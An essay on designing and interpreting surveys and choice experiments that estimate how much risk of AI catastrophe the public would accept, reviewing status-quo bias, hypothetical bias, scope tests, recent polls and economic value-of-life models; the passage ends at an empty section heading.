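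To measure the bias, researchers can randomly assign each respondent one of the three labels and keep the rest of the question the same. They should also vary which column shows the present, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the status quo first. If the limits differ between labels, it is best to report the limit from the neutral version, together with the range.

A second check adapts the reversal test that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. The researcher could ask people who reject AI more capable than today's whether they would like it to be less capable. Those who reject both changes think the present level happens to be about right, and the researcher can ask why. They may have a good answer, such as the disruption any change would cause.

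### A bias to remove or a preference to keep

Researchers disagree about whether to count the status-quo constant when they calculate how much risk people would accept. In the previous section's example, the limit was 2% with a constant of −0.8, but it would be 10% if the constant were left out.

The same decision reversed the result of a Canadian survey about protecting woodland caribou. Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009), in *Complexity in choice experiments*, calculated that a conservation programme in Alberta was worth $57 a year to the average household without the constant and −$258 with it. A second survey, in Saskatchewan, gave $103 and −$130.

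Boxall and his coauthors then examined why people chose the current situation. In both surveys, people chose it more often when the options differed on more attributes and when they had already answered more questions. In Alberta, the constant for the current situation grew by about 0.8 between the first question and the eighth, which is more than half its average size. People who are tired or confused can avoid a difficult comparison by choosing the current situation, so a long or complicated AI survey would probably understate the risk the public would accept.

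Boxall and colleagues estimated that the Alberta programme was worth $260 when they removed all the measured effects of complexity, and −$15 when they assumed a realistic number of differences between the options. Both estimates were imprecise. It is also unclear which is right, because people would face a complicated decision in a real referendum too.

Other evidence suggests that the constant is partly a real preference. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2009), in *Status Quo Effect in Choice Experiments*, analysed two surveys about forest biodiversity. Attitudes to biodiversity and objections to the survey's premise predicted status-quo choices in every model, while the perceived complexity of the questions was a less consistent predictor. *Public Resource Allocation, Strategic Behavior, and Status Quo Bias in Choice Experiments* notes that analysts typically treat choosing a change as evidence of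 what people want, but choosing the status quo as evidence of bias. This difference is hard to justify in a survey about AI, where distrust of AI companies, for example, is a real reason to choose the status quo.

The main estimate should therefore include the constant, but researchers should remove as much of the survey design's effect as they can. For example, they can begin with a single question that pairs one AI future with the present, before respondents get tired, and compare its constant with the one from later questions. They should also publish the limit without the constant, so readers can see how much difference it makes.

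Survey design can reduce the problem. *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments* (Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and Mariel, 2017) found that people chose the status quo more often when they faced more questions, a wider range of levels or alternatives that resembled one another. They also seemed to choose it more often in the common format of two new options plus the status quo. An AI survey needs a wide range of risks, but researchers could give some people five questions instead of ten and see whether the highest risk they accept is greater.

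### People who always choose the present

In the Alberta survey, 429 people answered all eight questions, and 88 of them chose the current situation every time. von Haefen, Massey and Adamowicz (2005), in *Serial Nonparticipation in Repeated Discrete Choice Models*, call this serial nonparticipation. Random variation explains little of it. People chose the current situation in about 59% of all answers, and if everyone had that same chance of choosing it in each question, only about seven people would have chosen it all eight times.

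Some of the 88 may have thought that no programme was worth its cost. Others may have objected to trading caribou against taxes or jobs, or picked the easiest answer. In an AI survey, the estimated risk limit can depend on which of these respondents the researcher drops. Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents always choose the status quo, and 450 of the other 800 would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the researcher keeps everyone, 45% of the sample accepts a 1% risk, so the median limit is below 1%. If the researcher drops all 200, 56% accept it and the median limit is above 1%. If 80 of the 200 were not paying attention and the researcher drops only those, 49% accept it and the median limit is below 1% again.

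Several checks help researchers tell whether respondents who reject AI futures mean it or aren't paying attention. One question should offer an AI future with higher income, better health, no losses and no added risk. Someone who rejects it may oppose AI itself or may not have read the question. Someone who accepts it but refuses every future with added risk has probably noticed the risk. In the first step of the two-step format, some pairs of AI futures should differ only in risk, because an attentive respondent will pick the safer one. Someone clicking at random will also pick the safer one about half the time, so researchers need several of these pairs, spread through the survey.

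Researchers should also ask people who always refused why they did. Someone who writes that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives has a risk limit of zero and should stay in the sample. Short written answers also reveal people who are not taking the survey seriously. The Existential Risk Observatory reports that some of the 300 Americans it surveyed on their awareness of extinction risk from AI gave unserious or self-contradictory answers.

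An appeal before the choices may reduce protest answers. *Reducing Status Quo Bias in Choice Experiments* tested an appeal that addressed objections to the cost of the options on a random part of its sample, and it reduced status-quo bias. An AI survey could instead ask people to set aside their objections to the survey and consider the futures as described. But this could also persuade people who object on principle to make trade-offs, which would artificially raise the measured limit on acceptable risk. It is safer to give the appeal to half the sample and ask those who still refuse why.

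The statistical model also has to allow for people who never trade. *Partially observable latent class analysis (POLCA)* (2016) explains that logit models identify them poorly. A logit probability never reaches exactly zero or one, so the model treats a person who would refuse any AI future as someone who would accept a sufficiently generous one. A hurdle model adds a separate probability, h, that a person doesn't trade at all. If q is the probability that someone who does trade happens to choose the present every time, the total probability of always choosing it is

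h + (1 − h) × q

von Haefen and colleagues found that hurdle models fitted the caribou survey much better. With the usual models, the median value of the programme was positive or negative depending on how they treated the constant, but with hurdle models it was always positive. This stability doesn't show that the non-traders were protesting or inattentive. As *Hurdle and Latent Class Approaches to Serial Non-Participation in Choice Models* points out, the same pattern may reflect considered choices. The researcher still has to decide what h represents before deciding whether those people count.

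### When nothing is at stake

The economist Anthony Scott wrote in 1965, "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say in a survey and what they would do if their choice had real consequences.

In surveys, people usually say they would pay more for things than they actually do. John List and Craig Gallet's 2001 review of experiments found that hypothetical values were about three times the real ones on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reported a median ratio of only 1.35, because a few very large exaggerations had raised the averages. If people are as careless with safety in a survey as they are with money, they will accept more risk in the survey than they would in real life.

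But accepting AI risk is more like selling safety than buying it. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1979 experiment by Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein on selling goose-hunting permits. Hunters asked about a hypothetical sale wanted about 60% more money than hunters who received real cash offers. If people similarly exaggerate the benefits they would need from AI, a survey that reports a 2% limit would understate the real limit, which would be about 3.2% in the simple additive model. Hypothetical bias could therefore raise or lower the measured limit, and researchers can't find out which by offering people a real transformed world.

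Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that it is more useful to ask whether respondents have a reason to answer truthfully. For that, respondents need to believe the survey is consequential, which Johnston and colleagues define as a non-zero chance that the answers will influence a decision and that respondents will have to pay for the outcome if it happens. For AI, they must also expect to bear the risk. If a government commissions the survey and intends to use it, researchers can truthfully tell respondents so. They can then ask how much influence people expect the results to have, and compare the risk limits of those who expect some with the limits of those who expect none. The comparison is imperfect, since people who trust the government to listen may also trust it to control AI.

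Consequentiality is necessary for truthful answers but not sufficient, because people who expect to influence a decision may answer strategically. For example, a respondent who has just seen an AI future with triple income and a 1% risk may refuse double income at 3%, even though they prefer it to the present, in the hope of a better offer. This would lower the measured limit. A yes-or-no vote on one proposal gives people less reason to do this, which is another advantage of an opening question with one AI future. If people accept more risk in that question than in later ones that offer the same bargain, they may be holding out in the later ones, though fatigue could have the same effect.

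Some surveys warn people about hypothetical bias before they answer. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found in 1999 that a long warning removed the bias from hypothetical votes on donations, but later studies had mixed results. The warning is also awkward to write for a survey about AI, since researchers don't know whether to warn people against accepting too much risk or too little.

### Whether people notice the size of the risk

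In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Respondents may have been putting a price on the idea of saving birds, with little thought to how many. The blog post *AI-megeddon*, from the University of Stirling, describes it as a general finding that stated preferences react to superficial changes of wording and too little to changes of substance.

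A scope test checks for this problem. Each person in a choice experiment sees several levels of risk, so it is easy to test whether the same person chooses AI less often at 10% than at 1%. This test is weak because people who see both numbers know that 10% is larger and may adjust their answers to be consistent, even if neither number means much to them. A stronger test compares two random groups, one shown only 1% in the opening question and the other shown only 10%.

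In an invented example, 58% of people choose AI at a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the share falls to 40% when the same people see a 10% risk, a logit model gives a limit of about 5%. But if 52% of a separate group that sees the 10% risk first choose AI, the same calculation gives about 13%. Most people in the separate groups seem to have reacted to the presence of a risk and paid little attention to its size. If a majority refuses AI even at the lowest risk, this insensitivity would instead make the estimated limit too low, or even negative.

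The two definitions of catastrophe provide another scope test. Extinction kills ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills one in ten, and it gives each respondent ten times the chance of dying. Someone who would accept a 0.3% risk of extinction should therefore accept close to a 3% risk of the smaller catastrophe, whether they care about humanity or only about themselves. If the groups given the two definitions report nearly the same limit, they probably reacted to the word "catastrophe" rather than to the number of deaths.

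If the separate groups' answers hardly differ even with visual aids and practice questions, the researcher shouldn't report a single percentage as the public's limit. Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that stated-preference surveys can pass scope tests, but researchers still have to show that each new survey does.

### Small chances that feel larger

People can read a probability correctly and still give it too much weight. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated this effect from choices between gambles in 1992. Their formula for losses is

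w(p) = p^0.69/(p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight people give it. A 0.1% chance gets a weight of about 0.8%, a 1% chance gets 4%, and a 10% chance gets 17%. By 30%, the weight is only slightly too high, at 33%. Someone who would accept up to a 4% risk if they weighed probabilities accurately would therefore refuse anything above 1%.

If people weigh risks according to the formula, the limit on the added risk they accept should depend on the baseline risk. Going from no risk to 2% adds about 6.2 points of weight, but going from 2% to 4% adds only 3.5. People told that the present carries a 2% risk should therefore accept more added risk than people told that it carries none. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different baselines. If the baseline makes no difference, people may be judging the AI risk without adding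 it to the other dangers.

Whether to correct for the weighting depends on how the result will be used. Researchers should leave it in if they want to find out which bargains people would accept, because it is part of how people decide. An economist who wants to multiply the value of avoiding a catastrophe by its actual probability should remove the weighting. It is better to estimate the weights from the survey's own choices, as Van Houtven and colleagues did, because the formula for small gambles may not hold for a global catastrophe.

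### When people replace the stated risk

A respondent may read that the risk is 2% and not believe it. Suppose people would accept a risk of up to 4% but act as though every stated risk were doubled. They will choose the AI future only at stated risks up to 2%, which they treat as 4%, so the researcher will report their limit as 2%. If they halved every stated risk instead, the reported limit would be 8%. In general, if people multiply the stated risk by k, the reported limit is the true limit divided by k.

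The choices alone can't reveal this error. People who treat the stated risk as twice as large give the same answers as people who mind catastrophe twice as much, because either difference doubles the weight on risk.

People may also mix the stated risk with their own forecast. Suppose someone gives three quarters of the weight to the stated risk and one quarter to a personal forecast of 10%. When the survey states 2%, they act as if the risk were 4%, so a true limit of 4% again appears as 2%. If their own forecast were zero, the same true limit would appear as 5.3%. Mixing can be detected because a person with a high forecast will act as though there were some danger even when the survey states none.

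Some people reject the premise that AI could cause a disaster. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, about 23% of those who disagreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority wrote that AI would not cause extinction. One person didn't see why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off". In a choice experiment, people with this view might accept AI at every stated risk, and the researcher would mistake their disbelief for a very high tolerance for risk.

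Researchers can test for replacement by changing people's forecasts and checking whether their choices change too. The Harvard event suggests that forecasts can move within an hour or so. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on the danger, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. A third of them raised their estimate of the risk, 7% lowered it and the rest stayed in the same range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring answer ranges, so it moved up by only one range.

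These people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and only about half the audience completed both surveys. The study had no comparison group. Soares co-wrote it, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. The event therefore shows little about how far the public's views would move. It does suggest that people surveyed just after a frightening news story could give different forecasts from people surveyed a month earlier.

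In an AI survey, a random half of the sample could read arguments about the danger before the choice questions. If their forecasts of catastrophe rise but their limits on acceptable risk stay the same, they are using the risks stated in the questions. If their limits fall, they may be using their own forecasts, although the arguments could also have made catastrophe seem worse. Asking afterwards how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be can help separate these explanations.

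A more direct remedy is to ask people what risk they had in mind when they chose, then use that figure in the model instead of the stated one. In the doubling example, they would answer 4% when the survey said 2%, and the model would recover the true limit. But the answers may be too unreliable. The Existential Risk Observatory found that many people gave a probability of extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk. Random errors in the reported risks would make people seem less sensitive to risk than they are, which tends to raise the estimated limit if it is positive. It seems best to keep the stated risks in the main model and use the reported ones as a check.

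### When people doubt the benefits

Respondents may also doubt that AI would double their income or cure most diseases. In the example from the previous section, better health contributed 0.9 to the value of the AI future. If people expected only half of that improvement, its contribution would fall to 0.45 and the limit would drop from 2% to −2.5%. Doubts about one benefit could therefore make a public that accepts some risk appear to accept none.

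These doubts may be reasonable, especially about who would receive the money. They matter to a government that wants to know whether people would accept a real programme. But a researcher who wants to measure risk tolerance needs to check whether people took the stated benefits as given.

After respondents make their choices, researchers can ask how likely they thought each benefit was. Researchers can also give a random group a stronger guarantee, for example by saying that a law already provides for the income payments. If this group accepts a higher risk, some people who saw the original version did not fully believe they would get the benefit. A guarantee that sounds too good may make people more suspicious, so researchers should try it in the pilot interviews first.

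### Rows that people skip

Because the table has seven rows and three columns, some respondents will read only the rows that interest them. Those who skip the risk row will seem more tolerant of risk than they are. In the same example, if a fifth of respondents ignored that row, the average risk weight would fall from 0.10 to 0.08 and the limit would rise from 2% to 2.5%. If a fifth ignored the health row instead, the limit would fall to about 0.2%.

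A latent class with a risk weight near zero is one sign that some respondents didn't read the risk, but its members may have read it and not cared. Questions in which two AI futures differ only in risk help distinguish these cases, because even people who care little about a catastrophe have no reason to prefer the more dangerous future. Researchers can also hide each entry until the respondent clicks on it, which shows what people looked at but slows the survey.

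Asking people which rows they ignored is less reliable. Stephane Hess and David Hensher reported in 2010 that people who said they had ignored an attribute often still gave it some weight. If researchers set that weight to zero for everyone who says they ignored the risk, they will overestimate how many people don't care about it.

### Preferences that change

People may form a view of such an unfamiliar bargain while answering, then form a different one the next day. Random changes mainly make the estimated limit less precise. If answers tend to shift in one direction, the limit depends on when the researcher asks. In the pill experiment, most of the people who changed their answer over eleven years moved towards refusal.

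The survey can repeat an early question near the end, and researchers can invite the same people back two weeks later to answer again. They should compare the share of people who give the same answer both times with the share expected by chance. If half of respondents choose AI each time, random answers would match half the time, so 75% agreement is only midway between chance and perfect agreement.

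People who know little about AI may have the least stable views. At the Harvard event, 9 of the 15 people with little prior knowledge raised their risk estimates, compared with none of the 10 who called themselves experts. These groups are tiny, and the survey measured how much risk people expected, not how much they would tolerate. Still, it would be worth giving part of the sample balanced information and time for discussion before they choose. If their limit differs from that of people who answered at once, the study should report both, because the first is a better guide to what people might accept after a public debate and the second is a better guide to how they would react to a proposal today.

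### A checklist for judging a study

In 1993, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill led to a dispute over surveys of environmental damage, a panel of economists and other experts published guidelines for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Johnston and colleagues endorse the panel's advice to frame the question as an advisory referendum, but note that few researchers followed its advice to interview people in person. The panel didn't consider choice experiments. Johnston and colleagues' own recommendations cover how researchers develop a survey, ask for values, analyse the data, assess validity and report the study. MARBEFES (2026), a European marine biodiversity project, still draws on these recommendations in its guide to stated-preference surveys.

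The following questions adapt this advice to AI catastrophe risk. A bad answer to the fourth or fifth matters most, because the percentage may then not measure risk tolerance at all.

1. Did a random sample of the public take part, after pilot interviews that tested the wording?
2. Did respondents have a truthful reason to think that their answers could influence a decision?
3. How far does the limit move when the label "present" moves, and when the researcher leaves out the status-quo constant?
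4. Did separate groups respond differently to small and large risks, and to smaller and larger catastrophes?
5. What risks and benefits did people have in mind when they chose?
6. How many people always chose the present, why did they do so, and whom did the researchers exclude?
7. Did people give similar answers when researchers asked them again?
8. Did the researchers choose their main model in advance and publish the full questionnaire and data?

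## What surveys about AI have found

Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the open web in October 2026 found no completed choice experiment in which people chose between the present and a future with transformative AI and a stated risk of catastrophe. One may exist, because the searches did not separately cover SSRN, NBER or the Open Science Framework, where economists and psychologists post working papers and study plans. For now, the best evidence comes from surveys with questions about something close to risk tolerance.

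### A 1% risk for a stable climate and longer lives

The closest result comes from a survey of 933 Australians that Noetel (2026) describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the other half would accept 1% or more, the median acceptable risk for these benefits is around 1%.

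That figure is uncertain because Noetel's article gives the result for only one level of risk, and people clicking at random would also split evenly. The margin of error on support is about 3 percentage points, but nobody can convert that into a margin of error on the acceptable risk without knowing how quickly support falls as the risk rises. The article also doesn't say how many people the catastrophe would kill or by when it might happen.

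Some of the Australians who refused might have rejected any risk at all, like many participants in the pill experiment. Others might not have wanted AI to transform the world even if it were perfectly safe, or might not have believed that AI would solve climate change. We can't distinguish these groups because the survey asked about only one level of risk.

According to Noetel, 80% of the survey's respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. If the longer delay achieves the same reduction, the typical respondent would wait 50 years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk, or about 11 years for each point.

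An Australian aged 45 would be 95 by the end of a 50-year delay, so for most adults, supporting the delay means living out their lives without advanced AI. Supporters who considered only their own lives were in effect choosing the present over an AI future with a 5% risk, so the highest risk they would accept must be below 5% for whatever benefits they imagined. But supporters who were thinking of their grandchildren may have wanted the delay because their grandchildren would still get advanced AI, at a much lower risk. These supporters could still prefer AI at a 5% risk to never having it.

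Noetel gives more prominence to the finding that 94% of respondents expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. He concludes that even the lowest expert estimates of catastrophe risk far exceed what the public will tolerate. Respondents were much more divided on the bargain. If half of them would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, then at least 44% would accept that risk while also expecting AI to be at least as safe as flying.

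These people aren't necessarily confused. The aviation question, as Noetel reports it, didn't mention anything they would have to give up for the extra safety, and they could have taken "AI systems" to mean the chatbot on their phone. Most people will reasonably choose a high safety standard when no trade-off is mentioned. Their answers show what they expect of companies and regulators, but not how much risk they would accept to get something they want.

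One of the researchers acknowledged this problem after an earlier round of the survey in 2024, in the discussion below *Australians are concerned about AI risks*. They said they didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the trade-offs more prominent, for example by telling people what they would lose under a cautious policy. The bargain in the newer survey at least mentions a benefit. Noetel argues in the same article for mandatory safety testing and other AI-specific rules, so it would be useful for researchers without a position on regulation to repeat the question.

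The survey was done well before the public warnings about AI in September 2026. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025. If some respondents relied on their own forecasts instead of the stated 1%, the same question could produce a different split now.

Ratings of AI's risks are even harder to interpret. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people rated what AI might do within ten years on scales that the researchers converted to run from −100% to 100%. The statement that AI "destroys humanity" got an average risk score of 42%, lower than the scores for AI knowing people's secrets (46%) and supervising their private lives (67%). Respondents thought surveillance was far more likely than extinction, and this probably influenced their risk ratings, since they can hardly think surveillance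 is worse. A single risk score therefore mixes how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and a choice experiment has to separate the two.

### Choosing between regulations

Unlike ratings, conjoint experiments require people to make trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study how people want governments to regulate AI. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

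The proposals had three attributes with two levels each. A proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. For each pair, respondents picked the proposal they preferred and then rated both on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

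People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This 12-percentage-point difference was roughly four times as large as the effect of who would develop the regulation or where it would apply. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those choices pulled both shares towards 50% without showing which aim people preferred. In the remaining pairs, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

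The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China it was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights. They suggest that people in China and India may care more about technology-driven growth.

This experiment cannot produce a risk limit because its choices don't specify amounts of risk or benefit. Someone who prefers the safety proposal might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for large enough benefits, or might refuse any chance at all. Respondents also couldn't choose to leave the rules as they are. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the approaches of several major powers don't match what citizens want. The data support this conclusion about direction, since people in most of the seven countries want more weight on safety than on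 innovation, but they don't show how much innovation people would give up.

People who saw AI as a risk to society preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. They may tolerate less risk, or they may tolerate just as much but expect AI to be more dangerous. Either explanation could also account for the differences between countries.

The ratings partly make up for the missing status-quo option. Even proposals that put innovation first got average ratings above the midpoint, which suggests that most people would rather have some regulation than none. But Chinese respondents rated everything higher, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. If so, the same rating means different things in different countries, and a survey about AI futures that treated the midpoint as the indifference point would produce risk limits that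 aren't comparable between countries.

The technical checks showed that respondents chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time. This did not bias the main results, because every attribute level appeared equally often in both positions. In a survey that always lists the present first, the same tendency would become part of the status-quo constant. A 55.8% share corresponds to a value of about 0.23 in the logit model. With the risk weight of 0.10 from the earlier invented example, that is equivalent to 2.3 percentage points of catastrophe risk, which is more than the 2% limit.

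Attention was another problem. The text of one question contained a hidden instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", whatever news sources respondents used, and about 39% failed to follow it. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the check as demanding, and the preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed. Skim-reading may be enough to compare two short proposals, but a table with seven rows, two of them probabilities, requires much closer reading.

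People with little education were hard to recruit online, so the researchers gave more weight to those who took part. In India, at least one respondent counted more than 17 times as much as the average respondent. This weakness matters more for measuring risk tolerance than for measuring broad attitudes, because respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs put less emphasis on safety than others did. An online survey that reached too few people outside this group could therefore overstate how much risk the public accepts, and giving a handful of answers heavy weights would not correct this well.

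An older conjoint experiment came a little closer to asking whether people want a technology at all. In a study published in 2022, Sönke Ehret examined when people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China would restrict or even prohibit AI systems. Both a system's economic effects and ethical concerns about it influenced the answers, and their relative influence varied by country. Prohibition is similar to a status-quo option because it keeps the new system out. But banning one kind of AI system is a much smaller decision than stopping a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and people's views of AI in 2022 are a poor guide to what they would accept now.

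### Polls about slowing down

Pollsters ask more directly whether AI development should continue. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slowly.

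Someone can think AI development is too fast without wanting it to stop. The answer also doesn't show why they would prefer a slower pace. Some people may want time for safety research, while others may want time to find a new job.

The same poll asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, about as many said the same of protecting workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation. At least three in ten must therefore have rated both control and innovation as highly important. The question didn't make them choose between the two, so their answers don't show which they would choose if the goals conflicted.

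People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older. Younger people have more years to lose in a catastrophe and longer careers for AI to disrupt, though they would also have more time to enjoy cures and higher incomes.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about more advanced AI. The institute is not a neutral sponsor, since it organised a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its report on the survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, accuses many AI companies of hampering efforts to create meaningful guardrails. The report also encourages independent researchers to run more such studies, which would be the best way to find out whether the survey's wording influenced the results.

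Nearly two thirds of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Those who said "never" may refuse any risk or may see no benefit worth having. Those who wanted proof of safety didn't specify how much risk could remain, and "safe" may mean a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to one respondent and a 1% chance to another. The combined figure is a good measure of opposition to developing superhuman AI now, but we can learn very little from it about how much risk either group would accept.

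### What a 48–31 split leaves out

A poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 is closer in structure to a choice experiment. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report, summarises the two options. One was that AI is good enough now, so development should pause to reduce the risks. The other was to continue development to obtain "significant benefits". The first option amounts to stopping at today's AI, which is also the most useful definition of the status quo in a choice experiment.

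The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of the 2,064 Americans surveyed wanted a pause in AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The poll also covered Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, with over 2,000 people in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report, says that support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%.

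Since more Americans chose the pause, it is tempting to conclude that the risk of AI is already above the public's limit. The logit model shows why this doesn't give a number. Among Americans who chose one of the two options, about 39% wanted to continue. That share corresponds to a value, V, of −0.44. In the additive model, the maximum acceptable risk is therefore

p* = p − 0.44/c

Here, p is the added risk that people had in mind, and c is the weight they put on each percentage point of it. The poll gives no value for either, so the table shows the limits that follow from the same 48–31 split under different assumptions about both.

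| Risk people had in mind | Limit if each point of risk has a weight of 0.10 | Limit if each point has a weight of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.4% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 25.6% | 29.1% |

So the same result could come from a public that would refuse even a perfectly safe AI future, or from one that would accept a risk of almost 30%. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from sampling.

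The table also assumes that everyone had the same risk in mind, which is certainly false. Suppose every American would accept up to a 5% risk for the benefits of AI. Those who think the risk is 1% would want to continue, and those who think it is 20% would want a pause. The country would look divided over how much risk to accept, even though people disagreed only about how dangerous AI is.

Pollsters would need to know what benefits each person had in mind, as well as what risk, to interpret the answers. "Significant benefits" could mean a better search engine or an end to cancer. Unless the survey describes the benefits, a government can't tell whether the risk limit people give applies to the trade-off it faces.

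The poll asked about the danger separately. According to The Blaze, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. We can't work out the missing p from these answers, because people attach different percentages to words such as "moderate". But the three groups add up to 63%, and only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and did not choose a pause.

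Some of them may have a high tolerance for risk. Others may have been among the 22% who didn't know, or may doubt that a pause would work. If everyone who didn't know had chosen to continue, a narrow majority would have favored continuing. A choice experiment that makes people pick one option would therefore need to check how firmly undecided people hold their answers.

Beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and not only tolerance of risk, may also explain part of the difference between political groups. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, while on the left 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue. People on the left were also more likely to expect danger, with 43% saying that AI posed a significant risk to humanity's survival or would almost certainly destroy it, compared with 34% of those on the right.

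International competition complicates the answers further. Irtafax reports that almost half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. But Digi24 reports that in several of the countries, a majority would accept falling behind if this made development safer. A respondent who thinks China would ignore a pause might vote to continue because they expect the danger to remain either way. They would then be comparing two AI futures instead of comparing an AI future with the present. To avoid this, the status-quo option in a choice experiment has to specify that development stops everywhere.

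The poll's timing may have raised support for a pause. It took place just after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. If the news made people expect a higher risk, more of them would choose a pause even if their risk tolerance hadn't changed.

With only modest changes, Politico's format could measure the highest catastrophe risk the public would accept for one set of benefits. The pollster could describe the same benefits to everyone, define the catastrophe, and say that a pause would apply worldwide. It could then randomly divide 2,000 respondents into four groups and tell each group that continuing carries a different added risk (0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20%). With about 500 people per group, each group's share who want to continue would have a margin of error of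 about 4 percentage points, which should be enough to show whether a clear majority turns into a clear minority as the risk rises.

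## Comparing the answer with economic models

Economists can calculate an acceptable risk of catastrophe without asking anyone about AI. They make assumptions about how much people value consumption (the goods and services they use) and being alive, then find the risk at which the AI future is no better than the present. If a survey gives a very different risk for the same trade-off, the researcher should find out why.

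### From the value of a life to a risk limit

The value of a statistical life is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, the value is $10 million, which is about what US agencies use. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) divides this by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 per year of life. It puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

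The calculation also needs a number for relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and let death have a value of 0. The value of a year of life is then

6 + ln(c) if risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility)

7 − 1/c if risk aversion is 2

Both formulas give a value of 6 at today's consumption. Doubling consumption raises the logarithmic value to 6.693, a gain of 0.693. Under expected utility, the acceptable risk is this gain divided by the difference in value between the good future and catastrophe, so it is 0.693/6.693, or 10.4%. The table shows the results for larger gains and greater risk aversion.

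| Consumption in the AI future | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times today's | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | Any risk below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.693 to the value of life, so enough doublings can outweigh almost any risk. With a risk aversion of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125. Even unlimited consumption can therefore raise the value of life from 6 to at most 7, and nobody should accept more than a 1/7 risk of catastrophe to get it.

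These limits depend on the value of a year of life. In his 2025 paper on AI safety spending, Jones uses a higher figure for consumption, $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption then justifies a 13.3% risk. With a risk aversion of 2, the ceiling rises from 14.3% to 18.2%.

The limits also depend on the status quo. If incomes would reach 1.6 times today's level without more capable AI, reaching twice today's level justifies a risk of only 3.3% with logarithmic utility and 1.9% with a risk aversion of 2. If a researcher compared results from a survey that used this status quo with the 10.4% in the table, they would see a gap that comes only from the difference in status quo.

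### How long to run a dangerous machine

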